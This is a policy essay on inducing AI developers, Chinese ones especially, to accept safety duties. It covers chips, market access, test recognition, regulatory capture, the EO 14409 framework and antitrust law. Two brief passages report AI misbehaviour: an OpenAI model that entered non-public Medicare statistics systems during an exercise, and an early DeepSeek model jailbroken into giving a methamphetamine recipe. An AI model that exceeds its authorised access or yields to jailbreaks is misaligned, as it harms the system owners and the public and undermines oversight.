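American developers often cite China as a reason they can't slow down alone. When Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That warning would be somewhat less persuasive if Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu accepted similar duties and outsiders could check that they complied. Chinese companies have signed several safety pledges, but they can't use most of the benefits that might attract a reluctant American developer, and their government strongly influences what they sign.

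### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the May 2024 summit, although 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. He thinks the others may have been interested even though they stayed away.

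Seven months later, 17 companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the first list. Each company promised to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, publish its models' abilities and limits, and study the risks of new uses such as AI agents.

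The Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul text and shares some of its wording, but its most important commitments are weaker. The Seoul signatories had to define intolerable risks, while the Chinese pledge calls only for "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and may have seen firm red lines as too restrictive.

The Chinese pledge, however, has more official weight. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and companies may expect its recommendations to become law. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made proposals that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

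Companies' record of keeping these promises is poor or unclear. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had done what they promised there. It also reported that DeepSeek was missing from an updated domestic pledge in July 2025. A reader's comment below the article disputes the point about DeepSeek, saying that the July document was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first pledge.

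The most detailed Chinese safety framework of 2025 came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, working with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. It describes a process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models. The two also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. In the United States, companies publish their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lacked numerical limits or truly independent audits.

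Some Chinese companies took further safety measures in 2026. In September and October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's use in cyberattacks. The companies took these steps without joining a foreign coalition.

Chinese law also requires developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the government, under rules from July 2023. They had registered 302 by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of that year, which compares the process to licensing. The registration tests cover political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A Chinese developer may therefore need more official approval than an American one to release a chatbot, yet face little scrutiny of whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

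### Why American benefits stop at the border

The NSA will not brief Chinese companies on detecting Chinese espionage. US agencies favour American products when they buy AI, and the Energy Department accepts only majority American-owned companies on sites such as Oak Ridge. Classified testing would require a Chinese developer to give an unreleased model to a rival government, which Beijing would be very unlikely to allow. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information partly to catch Chinese companies that copy their models.

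Even scientific contact has become harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bans American trade with the academy. Elmgren and colleagues note that the ban does not cover non-commercial contact, but that its limits are unclear enough to discourage people from such contact. The academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes.

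Beijing's approval probably matters more than any benefit to a company. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). China also had new export controls on AI by late October 2026. Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models, but the controls may give officials another way to stop a developer from showing its technology to foreign inspectors.

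The participation condition therefore applies twice, once to the company and once to its government. A deal worth $50 million a year to Alibaba will fail if Beijing thinks the inspectors will learn too much. If Beijing wants the deal, a company may have to join even at a loss. Inducements differ in which of the two they reward:

| Inducement | Who could offer it | Who gains most | Can it be withdrawn? |
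|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government and chipmakers | The developer and Beijing | Only future deliveries |
| Rented computing under monitoring | Cloud companies, if their governments allow it | The developer | Yes, quickly |
| Entry to foreign markets | The EU and other governments | The developer | Yes for online services, no for downloaded models |
| Recognition of Chinese safety tests | Foreign regulators | The developer | Yes |
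| A role in setting standards | Governments and international bodies | Beijing | Hardly, once the standards exist |
| Warnings about incidents | Governments | Beijing and the public | Yes, but the public could suffer |
| A reputation for safety | Auditors and customers | The developer | Yes, by withdrawing a certificate |

### The dispute over chips

Supporters of exchanging chips for safety point out that Chinese developers and their government both want better access to chips. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) described Beijing in May 2026 as trying to prevent new American export controls. O'Keefe and Belfield's proposals would give advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI.

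Opponents see such an exchange as a transfer of power. The same chips can train a safer chatbot, a better cyberweapon or a product that takes customers from American companies. According to Ryan's summary in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another and restrict their adversaries' access. Trump made a similar argument about cooperation on AI in general: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

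Both sides have a good point. A developer values chips because they let it build more capable models, so a shipment large enough to change its behaviour is also large enough to worry a rival. A few old chips wouldn't worry a rival, but they would also give the developer little reason to change its behaviour.

The United States has so far attached security conditions, but not safety duties, to chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed it would refuse them. Buyers needed adequate security procedures, and sales of each chip to China could not exceed half of its sales to American customers. The department did not ask buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that neither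 side had announced new export controls. The AI agreements the two governments announced in September covered talks and incident warnings but not chips.

This leverage may also be weakening. Asia Society's report on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai found that Chinese companies had adapted to the controls so thoroughly that tightening them further would bring smaller returns. It would also cost American companies revenue and damage trust between the governments.

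Adaptation matters because the compliance condition may no longer hold if Chinese chips improve. Suppose a Chinese developer will secretly skip safety tests unless it could lose access worth at least $200 million a year. If American chips save it $300 million a year compared with Chinese ones, the threat of losing them is enough to deter cheating. If Chinese chips improve and the saving falls to $150 million, the developer does better by cheating.

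Renting computing power to the developer would be safer than selling it chips. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and stop the service if the customer breaks the rules. But it may not know what the customer is calculating. A developer could also train a model abroad, copy the weights home and then ignore its promises. Beijing may also refuse to let its best developers depend on computers that another government could switch off.

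### Foreign customers and safety tests

Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, according to Asia Society, so foreign demand now drives their growth. Governments outside the United States could therefore offer access to their markets in return for safety commitments. In climate simulations by Hovi and his co-authors, access to the European market drew China into a climate club, and the EU is also a large potential market for AI.

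Chinese companies that sell models in the EU could sign its code of practice, but none was among the signatories the European Commission listed in August 2025.

Suppose a Chinese developer earns $400 million a year abroad, half of it in countries that decide to require a safety audit. If a quarter of its revenue is profit, losing those countries would cost it $50 million a year. It would be willing to pay $10 million for an audit, and could spend up to $40 million more on other duties before staying in those countries stopped being worthwhile. At $100 million a month, that would cover about 12 days of delay, though a smaller developer would probably lose less from each month of delay.

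Market access gives governments less influence over a developer that publishes its weights. A government can block a paid online service, but it will struggle to stop people from downloading model weights. DeepSeek would be especially hard to influence this way because, according to Asia Society, it has no conventional business model.

Reputation has a similar weakness. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. A business that builds a product on one of these models has reason to care whether the model resists misuse. Singer mentions an early DeepSeek model that was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. But someone who wants that recipe may prefer a model that is easier to misuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

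Customers also need test results they can use. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. However, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models, so a buyer in Jakarta or Paris can't use those results to choose a safer model.

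Testing would be more worthwhile under mutual recognition, in which a regulator accepts the results of tests carried out in another country. If a developer had to spend $5 million on testing in each of four countries, recognition would save it $15 million. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in July 2026 for mutually recognized standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

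Regulators could not yet fully accept each other's results, because the tests measure different things. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a CAICT comparison which found that Chinese tests focus on domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. A European regulator could not use a certificate showing that a model avoids forbidden political content to assess its biological weapons risk.

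The two countries could start where their testing overlaps. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has since added frontier risks to its benchmark. Shanghai AI Lab has also used Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. Regulators could recognize each other's results on cyberattacks and biology and leave tests of political content to each country. They would still have to watch for lenient testers, because one careless laboratory could let a dangerous model into every participating market.

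### Xi's proposals and Trump's refusals

The US and China began an AI dialogue in May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing. China then offered other countries a much broader plan. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization is independent of the UN. Besides China, Caixin Global names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. None of them has a leading frontier developer.

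The next day, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to align their rules and technical standards. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably a complaint about export controls. China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years.

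The new organisation could make safety duties easier for Beijing to accept, since following a rule China helped write doesn't look like giving in to Washington. But it may do little for safety unless its members agree on tests and someone checks the results. Its announced aims include safe and orderly development, cooperation and sharing AI's benefits, but the published summary describes no inspections. Offering China a larger role in other standards bodies would have a similar appeal. It would also sacrifice money or capability less directly than offering chips would, but other members would worry that China might use the role to weaken the standards.

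AI was already part of the trade talks when Xi visited Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their published descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

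On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the channel, Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" American and Chinese work on AI because the United States was ahead, and that the country would not be "putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that when the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his call for human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

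The incident channel is the most practical result so far. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. Without agreement on these points, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

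In a June accident, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese hospital system instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected American intelligence agencies. A quick message from Washington could have reassured them, but only if OpenAI had noticed the problem and told the US government.

The channel could therefore give both countries a reason to make their developers report serious incidents at home, but it gives developers no other reason to accept safety duties. As with security warnings to a holdout, neither government could gain much by threatening to close it.

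### Joining a coalition or making parallel promises

A US-led coalition would ask Chinese developers to accept rules written mainly by their rivals and inspections by people Beijing doesn't trust. The alternative is for each country to impose similar duties on its own developers and check compliance itself. Companies have already moved a little in this direction with the pledges made in Seoul and China, both of which include promises to test models and publish their limits.

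Ryan argues that a closed group of democracies could not verify what happens outside it and would lack legitimacy among countries that had no part in writing the rules. He prefers the example of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors, who were meant to deal with rivals as well as friends. He also acknowledges that talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft after years of work.

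Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that lies between a coalition and separate promises. It would work roughly like this:

1. Countries agree on an amount of computing used in training, above which a model needs strict oversight.
2. Auditors examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run.
3. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits.
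4. The network can pause development if it finds the risks unacceptable.

Developers could continue as long as the risks stayed acceptable, which should make the treaty easier to sign than one requiring an immediate halt. The treaty would still be a much bigger commitment than any pledge Chinese or American companies have signed.

| | US-led coalition | Parallel promises | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
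| Who checks a Chinese developer | Auditors approved by the coalition | Chinese institutions | Auditors overseen by a network of safety institutes |
| What Beijing must accept | Rules written largely abroad | Rules it enforces itself | International power to pause development |
| Main weakness | Beijing would probably refuse | Other countries may not trust the checks | Both governments would give up control over a vital industry |

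Governments would first have to agree on the threshold. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, whereas Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶. Suppose the largest American models use 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and the largest Chinese ones 5 × 10²⁵, because Chinese developers have fewer chips. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only the American models, so Washington would want a lower one. Both sides would also have to keep revising the threshold as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing.

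They would then need to trust each other's auditors. Evaluations cannot prove that a model is safe, so two honest institutes could disagree about whether to pause. China's safety association would also need to become a different kind of body. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff or budget and mainly handled relations with other countries.

Parallel promises look more achievable for now because they require neither integrating American and Chinese work nor global regulation, both of which Trump has objected to. His refusal to slow down would rule out limits on speed, but not commitments on testing, security and incident reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models, although China's public summary did not list that subject. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both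 countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their emphasis on competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

Open weights would make some Chinese promises easier to check. If Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had passed a test for helping with cyberattacks, CAISI could download the model and repeat the test, as it did with DeepSeek's models. Repeating the test would catch a false report, but only after the release, and would not work for models a company keeps private. It would also be one-sided, because Chinese testers can't download the best American models. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as supervised access to those models for its own testers.

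## Do exclusive benefits shut out competitors or capture regulators?

Membership rules can shut out small American developers as well as Chinese ones. A benefit large enough to change a big holdout's mind would be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and a developer that could not afford the membership duties would have to compete against rivals that received it. Raising the benefit brings in more holdouts but does more harm to companies that would like to join and can't. Large developers might welcome that harm, and they have the best chance of influencing the rules.

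### Why a large company may want costly rules

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, a pattern now known as regulatory capture. A government can keep out new competitors, which a company can't lawfully do by itself. A company that expects to gain millions from a rule will follow its drafting closely, while each customer loses a few dollars and hardly notices. Stigler's examples included the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a new major airline to start since 1938.

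Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) why a company might support a rule that costs it money. A company that cuts its prices to ruin a rival loses money immediately and may never recover it. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival has to charge more or sell less, and the company gains whether or not the rival survives. A rule that raises the company's own costs too can still increase its profits, if the price it can charge rises by more than its cost per unit.

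Suppose the duties of membership cost any developer $20 million a year, and developers normally keep 15% of revenue as profit:

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Duties as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.1% |
| Profit before the duties | $15 million | $3 billion |
| Profit after the duties | Loss of $5 million | $2.98 billion |

Many benefits also grow with a company's size. If membership added 1% of revenue to profit, the large developer would gain $200 million and the small one $1 million. The large developer would join and the small one would stay out, no matter how careful it was.

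Now suppose customers start to insist on buying from members, and $80 million of the small developer's business moves to the large one. If the large developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar, it gains $24 million, which is more than its duties cost, so it would have a reason to support those duties even if they did nothing for safety.

A company's selfish motive for supporting a safety rule doesn't make the rule wrong. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is as dangerous when a company with $100 million in revenue releases it as when a larger company does. It helps to ask whether a duty that costs less to comply with would prevent the same harm. Stigler's theory fits some cases less well, such as the White House accord of 2026. Meta's chief executive drafted it, but its duties are too light to raise a rival's costs by much.

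### The framework that only some companies saw

The voluntary testing framework under EO 14409 has drawn the most complaints. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits. Semafor's sources said that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the three companies saw an early draft but not the finished text. The difference matters because a company that edits a draft can change the rules instead of only learning them early at a briefing.

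According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended, but cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Officials therefore did not shut out every small company, but they generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

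One of these developers' two main objections was that the framework covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Nolan reports a fear that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models to open ones. Others thought the exemption for open models would help developers that were trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, since an exempt developer avoids a review of up to 30 days but can't tell a cautious bank that the government has examined its model.

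The other objection was to the secrecy. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. According to Nolan, developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and log who used it. Large developers probably have such an environment already, but small ones might have to build or rent it.

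Twenty-eight organisations from the left and right wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts may need to stay confidential, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

Officials answered only part of this. One told Politico that the administration was working with "many more" companies than the three that had reportedly seen the draft. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported two defences of the secrecy: national security was at stake, and the document was still changing. She also reported that officials had told companies they might add open-weight models later. In September, a White House official told Axios that the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on putting the framework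 into practice.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction seems right, since only the benchmark would help a developer train its model for the tests.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework in early September. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown.

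This may be a case of capture, but outsiders cannot tell because they cannot compare the draft, the companies' edits and the final text. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that the public cannot see which firms are shaping the framework. But the framework imposes delays on the leading closed developers and exempts their open-weight competitors, which would be odd if the leaders had written it to protect themselves.

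### Who counts as a trusted partner?

EO 14409 also created a dispute over which customers should be "trusted partners" and get a model before its general release. Partners can use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers get the model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

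Officials seem to have gained influence over who gets access to new models during the summer. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly but began with a small group of partners at the government's request, according to a company statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, then launched the model broadly in July. CNBC later reported that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would let officials decide which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

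Early access benefits the chosen customers but can hurt the developer. If officials reject one of the developer's largest customers, that customer may buy from a developer outside the coalition, which chooses its own early users. Trusted-partner status could therefore make developers less willing to take part unless they can predict which customers officials will accept.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what a partner does. Under these criteria, a regional water company might qualify because many people depend on its systems, even if it had no lobbyist in Washington. A rejected company could see which criterion it had failed, and favouritism would be easier to spot.

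The same proposal would change how the government decides which models the framework covers. At present the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models are assessed, but many depend on the Defense Department, which is a weakness if the department is in a dispute with one of those developers.

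Published criteria can still favour established companies. For example, a requirement for two years' experience with frontier models would sound neutral but would admit mostly existing partners.

### What competitors may agree on

Competition law limits what coalition members can do together and how they can treat outsiders. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason.

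Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to AI developers. A pause is the hardest case, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit output:

| What developers do | Risk under US law |
|---|---|
| Share test methods and accident reports | Usually low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Pause separately, with no agreement | Low |
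| Agree to pause together when a model fails a test | High |
| Hire the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Considerable, though objective tests would help their defence |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |
| Agree on a minimum price for safer models | Very high, even if the money pays for safety research |

Lighter duties therefore carry less legal risk. Developers can probably test one another's models legally, but an agreement to slow down may need supporting legislation.

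Excluding a competitor can also lead to a lawsuit. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer sued a trade association that had refused to give its new gas burner a safety seal. The manufacturer said that the tests were not objective, that its competitors had influenced them, and that gas companies would not supply gas to burners without the seal. The US Supreme Court let the case proceed. A coalition would face a similar claim if its members controlled a safety certificate and power companies or chip suppliers refused to serve developers without it.

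Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic pipe in its safety codes. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity from antitrust law. Members of a safety coalition can likewise face antitrust liability for packing the vote on a standard, even if the standard has a genuine safety purpose.

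In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a buying cooperative was not automatically illegal. Expulsion would be much more suspect if the group had market power or controlled something competitors needed. Withholding a modest benefit is therefore legally safer than withholding one developers can't do without, but the essential benefit gives holdouts a stronger incentive to join.

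EU law reaches similar results through different rules. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on a technical standard normally raises no concern if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A coalition that requires its members to follow its standard would not meet these conditions. It could still be lawful, but it would have to show that the benefits outweighed the restriction. A dominant company that controls a facility generally has to share it only if competitors cannot do without it and the company has no good reason to refuse.

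A shared safety standard can also discourage companies from exceeding it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that agreed to test for four weeks and no longer would risk a similar penalty.

Felstead suggested several safe harbours in 2025, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets them out:

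- Congress could extend a law on joint research, which guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law now excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could allow short, reviewable pauses after developers discover a specific danger.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of AI safety information, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
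- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out.

Legal protection could be a membership benefit. Developers that wanted to test models together might join an approved coalition to get this safe harbour, and the government could withdraw it from a member that broke the rules. But the safe harbour should not cover decisions about whom to admit, because a rejected developer would then have little defence against a coalition of its competitors.

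### Excluding developers for what they do

A coalition can avoid much of this harm if it rejects developers for careless conduct rather than for being small. The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules cover scale and funding as well as safety, so it selects partly on size. A more open coalition would admit any developer that met published safety duties, and would leave decisions on applications to people who don't work for any member.

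The duties would depend on what a model can do. A developer whose model gave no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks in a short initial test could skip the expensive duties. Revenue is a simpler measure, and Illinois uses it in its audit law, but a revenue threshold exempts a small company with a dangerous model, which is the kind of company that most needs an audit.

Members could share the expense so that a small developer can afford full testing. If the two developers in the earlier example each need $20 million of audits and security, a levy of about 0.2% of revenue would raise the combined $40 million. The small developer would pay $0.2 million and the large one $39.8 million.

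That makes membership less attractive to the large developer, which now needs a benefit worth $19.8 million more. A company with $3 billion in profit could easily afford this but might still refuse. The levy would far exceed a $2.5 million insurance discount, but it would leave most of a $100 million gain. The government could pay the small developer's share instead, since most of the safety benefit goes to the public.

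Open entry dilutes some benefits but not others. If a government distributes $600 million worth of power equally among members each year, six members get $100 million each, while 12 get $50 million each. With 12 members, a holdout that needed $100 million to join would stay out. Members don't have to divide up a shared list of suspicious accounts, and a certificate keeps its meaning when another careful developer earns one.

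A large developer may want to join partly because membership gives it an advantage over companies that can't. Suppose membership is worth $100 million to the developer, of which $40 million comes from sales that small competitors lose. If the coalition admits those competitors, the benefit falls to $60 million. The developer would still accept duties that cost $50 million, but no longer those that cost $80 million. Society would have less influence over the large developer, but more competition and safer small developers.

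Open entry can also win over developers that object to safety rules because they protect established companies.

### When officials demand loyalty

Officials can misuse a benefit as easily as companies can. Officials who can take away a developer's contracts or early customers for unsafe conduct can also threaten to do so if the developer criticises the president. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that EO 14409 could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool.

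There appears to be no public record of an official demanding loyalty in return for trusted-partner status. But the fear that one might has some basis, because a federal judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism in the dispute over military use of the company's models.

Just Security was more confident about the legal limits. It noted that EO 14409 invokes no law that would allow compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. Courts are less help against informal pressure, because if an official leaves a company off a secret list without explanation, the company may be unable to prove why.

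The threat of losing a benefit can discourage criticism even if officials never carry it out. Suppose a benefit is worth $50 million a year, and a developer thinks that criticising the government would raise its chance of losing the benefit by ten percentage points. Staying silent is then worth $5 million a year to the developer. The public would lose most if the developer withheld criticism about safety, such as a warning that the government's tests were too weak.

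Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit this kind of pressure. In an emergency, officials could still suspend a member at once, then defend the decision before an independent panel within 30 days.

Choosing the panel raises Stigler's problem of capture again. A panel funded by the large developers may favour them, and one appointed by the White House may favour the president's allies. A coalition could let several bodies choose the panel's members, for fixed terms that outlast an election. It could also draw its benefits from several sources, such as insurers, customers and more than one government, so that no single official could take them all away. But this would weaken discipline, because a coalition member that broke a safety rule could keep some of its benefits unless all of those sources agreed to withdraw them.
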